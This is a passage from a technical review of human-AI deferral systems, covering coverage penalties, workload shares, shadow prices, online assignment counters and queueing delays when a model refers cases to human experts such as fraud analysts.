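Equal shares can even raise accuracy. In another experiment, which used microscope images of mouse bone classified by eight annotators, the balanced system was more accurate overall than the unregulated one. With no labels missing, an unregulated system would favour the annotator with the best record on the training images, 86.59%. That annotator scored 84.45% on the test images, while a colleague scored 87.56%. Dividing the work kept the system from relying too heavily on one person's past record.

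Nguyen and colleagues also compared their system with three others on data with missing labels. With two simulated experts and 70% of labels missing, its average accuracy over all coverage levels was 71.2%, compared with 67.7% for the best alternative. The improvement came from how the system handles missing labels. We can learn little about workload control from this comparison, because two of the three alternatives used the same correction.

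They did try other ways to control the classifier's share. One was to add a penalty to the training loss:

*ζ* × (classifier's probability − target)².

With a target of 20%, the classifier decided no cases when the weight *ζ* was 1 and all cases when it was 50. Repeatedly narrowing the range between these weights did not help. The penalty for deciding all cases is 16 times the penalty for deciding none, so the result at a weight of 50 looks like a training failure rather than the effect of a badly chosen weight.

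### Limiting total human involvement

Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, found a penalty that worked for limiting experts' workload. For each case, their system can let the classifier decide alone, defer to one expert, or combine the classifier's answer with one expert's, which gives 2*M* + 1 options with *M* experts. The limit requires the average probability of the classifier-only option to be at least *ε*, so people should take part in at most a fraction 1 − *ε* of cases.

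If the average falls short, training adds the penalty

*β*ₖ × (*ε* − average)².

There is no penalty when the average is above *ε*. The penalty's weight changes during training, following *β*ₖ₊₁ = *λ*(*β*ₖ + *k*) with *β*₁ = 1. The penalty is weak at first, so the system can learn who is good at what before the limit becomes firmer.

The penalty's weight depends heavily on *λ*. By the hundredth step, it is about 11 if *λ* is 0.1 and about 4,950 if *λ* is 1. In tests on everyday photographs with simulated experts, accuracy at low coverage was much worse with *λ* = 1, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the strength of the penalty. But a weak penalty leaves the classifier's share below its target. For example, if raising the share by one percentage point adds 0.002 to the rest of the loss, training with a weight of 11 settles about 0.9 points below the target.

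Zhang and colleagues trained separate systems for coverage targets of 0, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on six data sets. On images of galaxies, the average probability of the classifier-only option matched the targets on new cases. Their system was generally more accurate than its competitors at the same coverage. They had added the same coverage limit to the competitors, so the advantage comes from other parts of the design, such as the freedom to choose between deferring and combining answers. With both options, accuracy on the galaxy images averaged 93.6% across the coverage levels, compared with 92.8% without deferral and 92.4% without combining.

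The limit does not divide work among the experts. On the Chaoyang images, Zhang and colleagues credit their system with picking out the pathologist who is almost always right. Relying on that pathologist is good for accuracy, but it can also leave one person with most of the work.

### A penalty for uneven work

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeferredSeg*, apply a softer control to medical scans. Their system marks which pixels of a scan belong to an organ or tumour, and it can pass individual pixels to an expert. Let *ρ*ⱼ be expert *j*'s average probability over all pixels in a training batch, with a lower bound *l*ⱼ and an upper bound *u*ⱼ. The penalty is

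Σⱼ [max(*ρ*ⱼ − *u*ⱼ, 0) + max(*l*ⱼ − *ρ*ⱼ, 0)],

and training multiplies it by 5. Each percentage point above an upper bound therefore adds 0.05 to the loss. This is a fixed charge that starts at the bound, and training will still exceed the bound if the extra work lowers the rest of the loss by more.

In a test on prostate scans with three simulated experts, the penalty raised the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, from 95.39 to 96.59 out of 100. The standard deviations were 1.64 and 1.46, so the improvement is uncertain. A system with one expert and without the penalty scored 96.86. The penalty may have fixed a problem caused by adding experts, but there is no sign that three experts did better than one.

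The bounds had little effect on the final division of work. Each expert was supposed to get at least 5% of pixels. Across 21 tasks with three experts each, only one expert on one task reached that level. On one set of liver scans, the three experts got 1.45%, under 0.01% and under 0.01%.

One reason is that the penalty uses average probabilities, while the finished system sends each pixel to whoever has the highest probability. An expert with a probability of 0.06 on every pixel meets the 5% bound but receives nothing if the model always has 0.80. The penalty can also miss an overload. If one of two deciders has a probability of 0.51 on every case, their average share is 51%, but they get all the cases.

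A share of pixels is also a poor measure of a doctor's time. Correcting 1% of the pixels in a scan may take much more than 1% of the time needed to review the whole scan. Tian and colleagues leave measuring the time savings to future studies. Their experiments used outlines that experts or a simulation had already drawn.

### In training or at assignment?

All three methods build the limit into training. Alves and colleagues argue that limits should instead be applied when cases are assigned, because staff availability changes from day to day. Nine analysts who may each be present or absent can form 511 possible teams, even if everyone present works a full day. Nguyen and colleagues took 12.8 hours on a graphics processor to train one system for the eight mouse-bone annotators, so training a separate system for every team would be impractical. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*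 (Dang, 2026) is also motivated by clinicians who work in shifts, and develops a method for a team whose members change while the system is learning.

To guard against absences, Alves and colleagues also avoid joint training and train the classifier on every case. However, a classifier can do better on the cases it keeps if it ignores the ones people will take. Okati and colleagues prove that a model trained to decide every case is usually not the best one for a system that defers. Its errors are balanced across all cases, so any adjustment that helps on some hurts at least as much on others. Once people take over some cases, the model's errors there no longer count, and it can improve on the rest. If people may take a fraction *b* of cases, Okati and colleagues' training method drops up to that fraction of the training cases, choosing those where the model does worst compared with people.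 It then retrains the model on the remaining cases and repeats the process.

An example with 72 points on a curve that alternates between shallow and steep illustrates the gain. The model can learn only one steepness, so it cannot fit the whole curve. Simulated experts make small random errors that vary along the curve, and they can take any number of points.

| Model | Who decides | Average squared error |
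|---|---|---|
| Trained on all points | Model alone | 0.0053 |
| Trained on all points | Best division for this model | 0.0020 |
| Trained for deferral | Best division for this model | 0.0009 |
| Trained for deferral | Division meant for the other model | 0.0031 |

Compared with the general model, a specialised model cuts the error by more than half when the experts take the cases it is not specialised for, but raises the error by about 50% when they take the wrong ones. The mismatch in this example comes from a different rule for dividing the points, but an absent analyst would cause a similar one.

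How much the classifier can gain by ignoring some cases depends partly on how flexible it is. The model in the example has to fit some points worse to fit others better. A model that can predict every kind of case as well as the data allow gains nothing by ignoring some of them.

The share of deferred cases also matters, because if people take only 5% of cases, training for deferral removes at most 5% of the training data and changes the classifier little. In Okati and colleagues' experiments on real data, their method reached the lowest error when people could take up to 80% of tweets or 60% of galaxy images. A bank's share depends on which cases its classifier handles. If analysts review 60 of 1,000 applications, they take 6% of the cases from a classifier that handles every application, but 75% from one that handles only the 80 alerts.

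Stable staffing is just as important. Suppose analysts normally take 60 of the 80 alerts, and the bank can choose between two classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy on the 20 alerts it normally keeps | Accuracy on the other 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 90% | 60% |
| General | 87% | 75% |

On a normal day, the specialised classifier makes 0.6 more correct decisions than the other classifier. If one analyst is away and 20 more alerts go to the classifier, the specialised one makes 2.4 fewer correct decisions than the other. It is therefore the better choice only if such absences occur on fewer than one day in five.

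Joint training can also weaken the classifier without any benefit. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) gives experimental and theoretical evidence that classifiers trained alongside several experts tend to underfit, meaning they fail to learn patterns in the data. But a classifier can also gain from joint training without giving up any cases, because experts' decisions may help it learn useful features. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), joint training with shared features beat joint training with separate ones on a standard set of clothing images, by about 0.5 percentage points with 8 experts and 0.3 with 32.

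*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) proves guarantees both for training the classifier and the deferral rule together and for training only the deferral rule around an existing model. The guarantees for the second approach need extra assumptions when there are more than two experts.

Nguyen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also object that the usual way of setting limits afterwards is impractical because it needs every case in advance. This method ranks all test cases by how strongly the system prefers the classifier, then gives the classifier as many from the top as the target requires. The objection holds when each case needs an immediate answer, but a bank that assigns a day's alerts together has the whole list. Zhang and colleagues also show that systems trained for 20% and 60% coverage perform quite differently under this ranking. A limit set at assignment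 can therefore control how many cases go to the experts, but it doesn't make a classifier trained for one level of staffing the best one for another.

Training for a limit suits an organisation with steady staffing, a simple classifier and a large share of deferred cases. Applying limits when cases are assigned works better where rosters change or where no expert may exceed a daily maximum. A bank can do both by training for its usual staffing and then applying each day's capacity limits to the model's estimates. The networks that Nguyen and colleagues train to fill in missing labels predict what each expert would decide, so they could serve as expertise models for batch optimisation. The classifier would still need enough training on the deferred cases to take over when an expert is away.

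## Assigning cases one at a time as they arrive

Batch optimisation works only if the bank can hold its alerts until it has the whole day's list. If applicants expect an answer within minutes, the bank has to assign each alert before it sees the next. A slot used for an ordinary alert at ten o'clock is then unavailable for a much harder one that arrives at three.

Suppose Analyst A has one slot left, and A's lead over the classifier on each future alert is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. If one more alert will follow the current one, saving the slot is worth 0.20 on average, so A should take the current alert only if A's lead on it is above 0.20. If two more will follow, saving the slot is worth 0.275, because the bank can use it on the first if A's lead on that alert is 0.35 and otherwise keep it for the second. If three more will follow, saving it is worth about 0.31. The shadow price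 of an unused slot therefore falls as fewer alerts remain.

Resettlement agencies face the same problem with refugees. In the United States, an agency learns each week which families it must place, and each of its local offices can take a limited number of people a year. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) studied six years of arrivals at one agency, HIAS. HIAS's software sent each week's refugees to the places where they were most likely to find work, without regard to later arrivals. Many refugees had the same best place, but some gained much more from it than others. In simulations of 2016 and 2019, this greedy method used about four-fifths of the capacity on the first half of each year's refugees, with each slot weighted by its shadow price (how much one more slot at that office would raise expected employment).

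### A price estimated from past cases

The simplest remedy is to estimate each expert's shadow price from past cases and subtract it from the value of assigning that expert a new case. *A Dynamic Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Linear Programming* (Agrawal, Wang and Ye, 2009) calculates the optimal prices for a small first fraction of the cases and applies them to the cases that follow. It recalculates the prices each time the number of past cases doubles.

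The method provably comes close to the best possible total if the cases arrive in random order, their number is roughly known, and every limit is large. The last condition is hard to meet. For three analysts and 80 alerts, a guarantee of about 90% would need limits of around 2,000 slots each, ignoring a constant factor. The method may still work with 20 slots, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

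Ahani and colleagues instead simulate the rest of the year by drawing at random from the arrivals of the previous six months. They solve the assignment problem for several simulated futures, average the shadow prices, and subtract them from the new refugees' chances of finding work. When given the number of people who would arrive, the method reached 98% to 99% of the employment possible with perfect foresight. The greedy method reached 89% to 92% in most years, which meant 50 to 100 fewer people in work each year. In 2018 the greedy method reached 99%, because arrivals filled only 48% of the places and saving places has little value when most stay empty. All these figures count predicted employment, so they measure the quality of the allocation, not of the predictions.

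A price from the past goes wrong when the future differs from it. Suppose an analyst has 20 slots, the bank expects 80 alerts, and the analyst's lead over the classifier is spread evenly from 0 to 0.40. A price of 0.30 fills the slots exactly. The table shows the expected gain over the classifier if the bank keeps that price all day:

| What happens | Gain at a price of 0.30 | Best possible gain |
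|---|---|---|
| 80 alerts, as expected | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| A surge to 160 alerts of the usual kind | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 80 alerts, but leads are 0.20 higher in the second half | 8.0 | 10.0 |

In the surge, the slots run out about halfway through, and the classifier has to decide the remaining alerts. The change in the mix does more harm. The analyst spends ten slots in the first half on alerts that no longer warrant them. In the second half, 30 of the 40 alerts meet the threshold for using a slot, but only ten slots remain, and they go to whichever of those 30 arrive first.

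HIAS's records include one year with more refugees than expected and one with fewer. In 2016, the method of Ahani and colleagues would have used a forecast of about 3,770 refugees, but 4,150 came. The best places ran out after about 3,770 arrivals, and predicted employment fell sharply for everyone who came later. In 2017, a change of government cut arrivals to 65% of the planned capacity, so the method held back places for people who never came. It still reached 95% of the best possible result, or 97% if it used the government's late correction. In further simulations, performance fell faster when too many people arrived than when too few did.

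A bank can also adjust the price during the day, raising it when an analyst's slots fill faster than planned and lowering it when they fill more slowly. The planned rate is the analyst's number of slots divided by the expected number of cases, so this method needs the same forecast. Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar (2022), in *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty*, prove that no method can fully make up for lacking it. In their general version of the problem, a request may use any amount of a resource, and the number of requests lies between *τ*₁ and *τ*₂. The largest share of the hindsight optimum that any method can guarantee shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ln(*τ*₂/*τ*₁). Their method comes close to this limit by planning a different rate of use for each stage of the period.

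Online advertising has the same problem when breaking news suddenly sends many people to a website. Esfandiari, Korula and Mirrokni (2017) wrote in *Online Allocation with Traffic Spikes* that they knew of no large advertising system that used forecast-based allocation without modifying it to handle bad forecasts. Their method uses a forecast and switches to a second method when traffic stops matching the forecast.

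### A counter for each agent

Wu and colleagues don't need the forecast because they limit each agent to a long-run share of the cases instead of a fixed number. If twice as many cases arrive, each agent receives twice as many, so the shares don't limit how many cases an agent can receive in a day.

Their algorithm keeps a counter *Q*ₐ for each agent, starting at zero. Each new case goes to the agent with the highest value of

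estimated accuracy on this case − *η* × *Q*ₐ,

where *η* is a penalty that the organisation chooses. After every case, each counter changes to

max(0, *Q*ₐ + *I*ₐ − *α*ₐ),

where *I*ₐ is 1 for the agent who got the case and 0 for the others, and *α*ₐ is the agent's share. The counter rises when an agent gets more than its share and falls when cases go elsewhere.

Take two agents with equal shares and a penalty of 0.5. Agent 1 has a 0.9 chance of being right on every case and Agent 2 a 0.8 chance:

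| Case | Counters before | Adjusted scores | Goes to | Counters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.90 and 0.80 | Agent 1 | 0.5 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.65 and 0.80 | Agent 2 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.55 | Agent 1 | 0.5 and 0 |

Assignments alternate between the agents, which does no harm here because the cases are all alike. When cases differ, assignments don't have to alternate. After Agent 1 takes the first case, its charge is 0.25, so it would still get the second if its lead on that case were more than 0.25. Its counter would then be 1, and it would need a lead of more than 0.5 to get a third case in a row.

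The counter that Wu and colleagues call a "virtual queue" tracks an agent's share of the cases, so it would not show a backlog of unfinished reviews. Agent 1's counter is 0.5 after the first case whether that case takes a second or an hour. It drops back to zero when the next case goes to Agent 2, even if Agent 1 is still working on the first.

The charge *η* × *Q*ₐ takes the place of the agent's shadow price, and the algorithm finds it without solving an optimisation problem. Wu and colleagues checked this on their bell-curve example, where the first agent may take 30% of the cases and the correct price difference is 0.481. Over 50 runs of 5,000 cases each, the agents received 30.0% and 70.0% of the cases, and the difference between their charges averaged 0.471 over the last 500 cases. The difference varied considerably around this average. Each case the first agent takes raises its charge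 by 0.35, so individual decisions often use a price that is too high or too low.

### What the penalty buys and what it costs

The algorithm has to learn the agents' accuracies as it goes. After each case, it sees whether the chosen agent was right, and it updates its estimates for that agent alone. Wu and colleagues measure the resulting regret, which is the number of correct decisions the method loses compared with the best policy that has the same shares and knows everyone's true accuracy. They prove that over *T* cases

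regret ≤ *ηT* + the learner's own regret.

The second term is the loss from choosing by estimated rather than true accuracies, given the counters.

The first term comes from the moving price. To see why, suppose the true accuracies are known, and let *L* be half the sum of the squared counters. Sending a case to agent *a* raises *L* by at most 1 + *Q*ₐ − *M*, where *M* is the average of the counters, weighted by the agents' shares. The best policy does not use the counters, so the counter of the agent it picks is *M* on average. The algorithm picks the agent with the highest adjusted score, so its expected loss in accuracy relative to the best policy is at most *η*(*M* − *Q*ₐ). By the bound on the rise in *L*, this is at most *η* × (1 − the rise in *L*). Since *L* starts at zero and never becomes negative, these losses add up to at most *ηT*.

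A lower penalty reduces this term but lets agents stray further from their shares. With *A* agents, no counter can exceed *A*(1 + 1/*η*) + 2, and an agent can never be ahead of its share by more cases than that. For two agents and 2,000 cases, the two guarantees are:

| Penalty | Loss from the moving price, at most | Cases ahead of share, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 24 |
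| 0.032 | 63 | 67 |

The last row uses *η* = √(*A*/*T*), the value Wu and colleagues choose for their combined result. With this value, the regret grows in proportion to √*T*, so the loss per case shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Their experiments use a fixed penalty of 0.5, for which the bound on lost accuracy is nearly useless because it allows half of all decisions to be lost. The bound on shares is tight at that penalty and holds however accurate the estimates are. The bound on the learner's own regret covers only an exact form of one learning method, while the experiments use approximations of it or a different method.

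In tests with several penalties, lower ones gave fewer errors, as expected, but at zero the system ignored the shares. At a penalty of 5, it did little better than random assignment. With equal shares, that setting imposes a 2.5 penalty on an agent who has just taken a case, more than any difference in accuracy can offset, so the agents strictly alternate whatever the case.

### Tests on eight data sets

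Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm with two agents at a time. In four of the data sets, both agents were classifiers that had learned from different features of the same records. In the others, the agents were two language models, two classifiers from different hospitals, or a person and a neural network. The system estimated accuracy with either a logistic model or a set of decision trees, and it either always used its best estimate or deliberately explored, for four methods in all.

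They ran each method on 100 random orderings of the same cases and gave the first agent a share of 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80%. The table shows how far the error rate fell below that of random assignment with the same shares, from the worst combination of method and share to the best:

| Task | Agents | Cases | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will take out a term deposit | Two classifiers | 12,357 | 4.80 to 10.70 |
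| Who will default on a credit card | Two classifiers | 9,000 | 1.30 to 4.40 |
| Who will accept a coupon | Two classifiers | 3,624 | 0.60 to 1.80 |
| Who has heart disease | Two classifiers | 21,000 | 1.30 to 4.40 |
| Which comments are toxic | Two language models | 5,880 | 4.07 to 6.65 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Two language models | 217 | 2.47 to 6.15 |
| Tumours in tissue images (Camelyon17) | Two hospitals' classifiers | 2,000 | 4.25 to 8.03 |
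| Objects in noisy photographs (ImageNet16H) | One person and a neural network | 2,000 | 1.26 to 4.21 |

The algorithm beat random assignment everywhere, but some of the reported gains may be wrong or unusually large. The credit-card and heart-disease rows are identical, including their standard errors, which suggests a copying mistake. The term-deposit result matches the most favourable of five random ways to divide the features between the two classifiers. At equal shares, the method that used trees and its best estimates gained 10.7 points with that division and between 1.5 and 8.0 with the other four. In a wider check with 25 divisions, the gain was always positive, and larger where the two agents were better at different cases.

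On Camelyon17, each classifier had learned from one hospital's images and was right on 69% of the images from a third hospital, so random assignment would have an error rate of 0.31. With equal shares, the algorithm reduced this to about 0.23. An offline benchmark with no capacity limits reached 0.16. The benchmark also divided the images roughly in half, so requiring equal shares explains little of the gap. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the algorithm having to learn during the test. Some of it probably has other causes, because the benchmark had already learned from the answers to the images it was assigning, and a penalty below 0.5 would have reduced the algorithm's errors.

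Only ImageNet16H involved a human. The researchers paired one annotator's recorded answers with a neural network they had trained further for the task. One of the two was right 77% of the time and the other 86%. Using only the amount of noise in each photograph, the system cut errors by one to four points. However, the test used only 200 photographs, each repeated ten times with the same recorded answers. Shuffling them 100 times shows that the order hardly matters, but it can't show how the method would do with other photographs or another annotator, let alone with a person who gets tired or learns.

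The appendix reports tests on larger teams made up only of language models. Three models answered questions from three subjects, and five models answered questions from five subjects. The researchers varied the share of questions assigned to one large model, divided the rest equally among the other models, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The algorithm again made fewer errors than random assignment in both settings.

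Another extension would be closer to a bank's situation. Two agents have limits, and a third, with an error rate of 30%, can take any number of cases. All four methods did better than the third agent alone and than dividing the cases at random between the other two. The guarantee about shares doesn't cover this version, because its proof needs a counter for every agent and the third agent has none.

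### Limits that make the system try everyone

A system that learns from its own choices can permanently underrate an analyst. If an analyst makes mistakes on the first few cases, the system lowers its estimate of that analyst's accuracy and assigns them no more cases, so the estimate never recovers. Systems usually address this problem by exploring. Thompson sampling, the method Wu and colleagues used, draws a random value from the range of plausible accuracies for each agent and acts as if it were true. It will sometimes draw a high value for an agent about whom little is known and give that agent a case. Dang explores more directly, by occasionally choosing at random among the available options.

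In the experiments, always using the best current estimate worked about as well as Thompson sampling. Wu and colleagues think the shares are the likely reason. An agent with a positive share can't be left out for long, since the other agents' counters rise until that agent gets a case, and each case brings new information. This would let a bank learn about its analysts without sending applicants to a less suitable reviewer just to experiment.

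The variety of the cases alone could also explain this result. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani and Bayati, 2017) proves that with two options, a method that never explores can learn at the best possible rate if the cases are varied enough. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing both methods on the same data without shares.

Shares also guarantee each agent some cases, but not cases of every kind. If the system wrongly rates Analyst C as poor at stolen identities, it can fill C's share with other alerts and never get the evidence to correct that rating.

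### Why medium-sized batches did best

Wu and colleagues also let cases collect into batches before assigning them. The system first decides how many cases each agent gets. If two agents have equal shares of 11 cases, one gets six and the other five, and the counters carry the difference over to the next batch. The system then chooses which cases go to each agent by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, and it learns from the results once the batch is finished.

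On the term-deposit data, batches of 100 gave slightly fewer errors than assigning cases one by one. As the batch size increased from a few cases to the full data set of 12,357, errors first fell and then rose. In a small batch, the system has few cases to compare, and the fixed counts can force one onto the wrong agent. Larger batches give it more cases to compare, but it learns nothing from them until the whole batch has been assigned.

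*Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020) states that batching only makes the problem easier, because a method can always ignore the batches and take the cases one by one. That is true when the estimates are fixed in advance, as they are for refugees. Large batches do harm only when the system must wait for their results before it can learn. Consistent with this, larger batches helped a little in *FiFAR*, where the expertise model was already trained.

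### When the results come late

The algorithm needs known, fixed shares, and it must learn whether each decision was right before it assigns the next case. A hospital that has settled on a 90/10 division meets the first condition, but a bank whose analysts take leave meets it only if it resets the shares each time. The second condition is harder to meet because a bank may discover a fraud only weeks after opening the account. Wu and colleagues point out that standard learning methods can accept late results. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025) studies the further problem of a learner that can track only a limited number of cases with pending results.

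Sometimes the result never comes. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a language model answers questions and gives a confidence level for each answer, but the system receives feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. Suppose answers at one confidence level are right 70% of the time, but the first three that experts check are all correct. A plain average of those three gives an estimated accuracy of 100%. The system then stops deferring questions at that confidence level, so experts check no more of these answers and the estimate is never corrected.

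The paper's remedy is to replace the average with the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. With 1,000 questions expected in total, three correct answers out of three give a value of only about 5%, and 30 out of 30 give about 74%. The system therefore keeps deferring to the experts until there is good evidence that the model can manage alone. Fixed shares would also keep sending some questions to the experts, but those questions might all come from other confidence levels, which would leave the mistaken 100% estimate uncorrected.

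## How each referral delays the cases behind it

A limit of 20 cases a day controls how many cases an analyst gets, but not how long each one waits. If ten alerts reach the analyst within a few minutes, the tenth applicant waits for nine other reviews. The counters of Wu and colleagues don't prevent this, because they only track shares. To account for waiting, the bank needs to know how much delay each deferral causes.

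### Why cases wait even when there is enough capacity

The arrival rate *λ* is the average number of cases that reach a reviewer per hour. The service rate *μ* is the number the reviewer finishes per hour while busy. Their ratio, *ρ* = *λ*/*μ*, is the utilisation.

If utilisation is above 1, the queue grows without end. A reviewer who can finish 10 cases an hour but gets 11 falls behind by one case an hour. After a 40-hour week, 40 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait four hours.

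The bank can always lower the arrival rate by deferring fewer cases, but this may conflict with its safety rules. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, consider an organisation that requires a person to review every case above a set level of risk. If those cases alone arrive faster than the reviewers can handle them, every policy either breaks the rule or lets the queue grow without limit. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers or turn cases away.

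Cases also wait when utilisation is below 1, because they arrive unevenly. The reviewer is idle in quiet spells and cannot save that time for when several cases arrive at once.

The simplest model of these delays assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, and that review times follow an exponential distribution. The expected time left in a review is then always 1/*μ*, however long the review has already taken.

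Let *L* be the average number of cases in the queue, including the one under review. A new case finds *L* cases ahead of it on average, and each needs another 1/*μ* hours, so its average wait is *W* = *L*/*μ*. Its own review takes a further 1/*μ* hours. Since *λ* cases arrive per hour and each stays for *W* + 1/*μ* hours, *L* must also equal *λ*(*W* + 1/*μ*). Combining the two equations gives

*W* = *ρ* / (*μ* − *λ*).

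For a reviewer who can finish 10 cases an hour, the average wait is 24 minutes at 80% utilisation, 54 minutes at 90% and 114 minutes at 95%.

### How much waiting one more case causes

Suppose the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival and has *v* hours of work left when an extra case arrives. The extra case needs *x* hours of review. It waits *v* hours itself, and it delays later cases in two ways:

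- Without the extra case, the reviewer would clear the existing work in *v*/(1 − *ρ*) hours, because new cases keep taking up a fraction *ρ* of the time. During those hours *λv*/(1 − *ρ*) cases arrive, and each now waits *x* hours longer.
- After that, the reviewer would have had some idle time, which now goes to the extra work. The delay shrinks from *x* hours to zero while another *λx*/(1 − *ρ*) cases arrive, so these wait *x*/2 hours longer on average.

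The extra waiting for other cases therefore adds up to

*λx*(*v* + *x*/2) / (1 − *ρ*).

Jacobovic and Mandjes (2022), in *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes*, credit the average of this quantity over all backlogs to a 1998 paper by Haviv and Ritov. With exponential review times, *v* averages *W*, *x* averages 1/*μ* and *x*² averages 2/*μ*². The formula then simplifies to *λ*/(*μ* − *λ*)². For the reviewer who finishes 10 cases an hour, this gives:

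| Utilisation | Wait of the extra case | Extra waiting for other cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4 hours | 2.0 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 0.9 hours | 9.0 hours | 9.9 hours |
| 95% | 1.9 hours | 38.0 hours | 39.9 hours |

The last column shows the total delay that referring a case causes for other cases. At 90% utilisation, a review that takes six minutes on average delays other cases by a total of nine hours. Raising utilisation to 95% adds only one case every two hours, but makes this delay four times as long.

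A fixed charge per review does not account for the delay each referral causes to the cases behind it. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) calculates the highest review fee at which deferral still saves money, but the fee in its model does not depend on how many cases are waiting.

The delay a case causes grows faster than its length. At 90% utilisation, a case that takes exactly six minutes adds about 8.6 hours to the combined waiting time of other cases, while a case that takes 30 minutes, five times as long, adds about 52 hours, or six times as much.

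The total waiting time a new case adds also depends on the reviewer's current backlog. With exponential review times and 90% utilisation, the average is 0.9 hours if the reviewer is idle, 5.9 hours if there is half an hour of work ahead of the new case, and 10.9 hours if there is an hour.

### When a less accurate but idle expert should get the case

Suppose Analyst A is right on 95% of cases and Analyst B on 90%, and each finishes 10 cases per hour of work. A wrong decision costs the bank $100 and an hour of waiting costs $1. Sending a case to A rather than B therefore saves $5 in expected error costs. B is busy only 20% of the time, so a case sent to B has a congestion cost of about six cents.

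When A is at 80% utilisation, sending it a case has a congestion cost of $2.40, so A should get the case. At 90% the congestion cost is $9.90, so B should get it. The two choices are equally good at about 86%. If the bank counted only the case's own wait, it would still choose A at 95% utilisation, because that wait costs $1.90.

If the bank can see A's backlog, it can do better than a rule based on average utilisation. When A's average utilisation is 90%, the case should go to A if A has less than about 25 minutes of work waiting, and to B otherwise. This cut-off applies if later cases keep going to A whatever the backlog. If the bank sends some of them to B, fewer cases will queue behind this one, so the cut-off will be somewhat higher.

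Referring a case to an idle expert can also delay later cases. Jacobovic and Mandjes give the example of an emergency-room bed reserved for urgent patients. A regular patient could use the bed while it is empty, but an urgent patient may arrive a minute later. The same formula applies, with *v* equal to zero. If a senior reviewer at 90% utilisation is idle, an extra six-minute case adds about 27 minutes to the total waiting time of later cases, but an extra one-hour case adds 45 hours.

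Similar trade-offs arise when reviewers differ in speed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Routing Jobs in Heterogeneous Queueing Systems* (2024) tests a 1981 rule that uses a slower server only when the number of waiting jobs exceeds the combined speed of the faster servers divided by the slower server's speed. If one reviewer finishes 10 cases an hour and another finishes two, the slower one should stay idle until more than five cases are waiting. The faster reviewer needs 30 minutes to finish five cases, which is as long as the slower reviewer needs for one. The rule assumes that hardly any new cases arrive. In the paper's simulations of busier systems, the best policy also used a threshold for each slower server.

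In call centres, accuracy affects the queue because callers whose problems remain unsolved ring again. An agent who takes 10 calls an hour and solves 60% of them settles six problems, while a slower agent who takes eight and solves 90% settles 7.2. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026) traces this idea to a 2005 paper by de Véricourt and Zhou. Its own method weighs the value of solving a caller's problem against penalties for transfers, waiting and callers who hang up.

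### A deferral rule that depends on the backlog

To set the cut-offs exactly, a system has to plan the current decision and later ones together. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues do this in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* for a language model that answers questions and can defer them to human experts. Time passes in rounds, and each round in their main tests has three steps:

1. A question arrives, and the language model answers it 20 times. The system takes the most common answer. The share of the 20 attempts that agree with it is the confidence level, which can take 21 values from 0 to 100%.
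2. The system looks at the confidence level and the number of questions in the queue. It then either accepts the answer or adds the question to the queue, which can hold eight.
3. The experts finish one waiting question with a probability of 0.35, and none otherwise.

A wrong answer that the system accepts costs 1, each review costs 0.25, and each question in the queue costs 0.03 per round. The best policy defers a question if

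1 − accuracy at this confidence level > marginal cost of deferral.

The left side is the expected cost of accepting the answer. The marginal cost of deferral is the review cost plus the expected rise in all future costs from adding one more question to the queue. The system can also compare the accuracy with a threshold of 1 minus the marginal cost.

To find the marginal cost, the system starts with the last round and works backwards. In the last round, nothing can arrive behind the deferred question, so only its own wait counts. With *b* questions already in the queue, the marginal cost is 0.25 + 0.03 × (*b* + 0.65)/0.35, which gives these thresholds:

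| Questions in the queue | Defer if the accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 8 | Cannot defer |

An answer with a 50% chance of being right therefore goes to the experts if two questions are waiting, but not if four are. If waiting did no harm, the threshold for referring an answer would be a 75% chance of being right whenever the queue had room.

In earlier rounds, a deferral can also delay questions that have yet to arrive. Saketos and colleagues prove that a longer queue never lowers the marginal cost of deferral, and that no threshold in any round is higher than the one for an empty queue in the last round. They start from the cost of clearing a queue of *b* questions at the end, which is proportional to *b*(*b* + 1)/2. Each additional question adds more to this cost than the one before, and they show that the same is true in every earlier round.

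### Learning from answers that come back late

The system has to learn the language model's accuracies only from the questions it defers to experts. When experts have a queue, each label arrives only after a wait, and each deferred question lengthens the wait for the questions behind it.

Saketos and colleagues apply the remedy from the previous section. They use the lowest plausible accuracy for each confidence level in the deferral rule, and they recalculate the marginal cost as labels come in. These low estimates lead mostly to extra deferrals, and the labels from those deferrals then correct the estimates. But if the system underestimates the language model's accuracy, it also predicts that it will defer many later questions. This raises the marginal cost, so the system may accept an answer it should have deferred.

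They measure regret in added cost rather than in lost correct decisions. For *K* confidence levels and *T* rounds, they prove two upper bounds:

- If every accuracy that differs from a threshold is at least *γ* away from it, regret grows no faster than *K* log(*T*)/*γ*.
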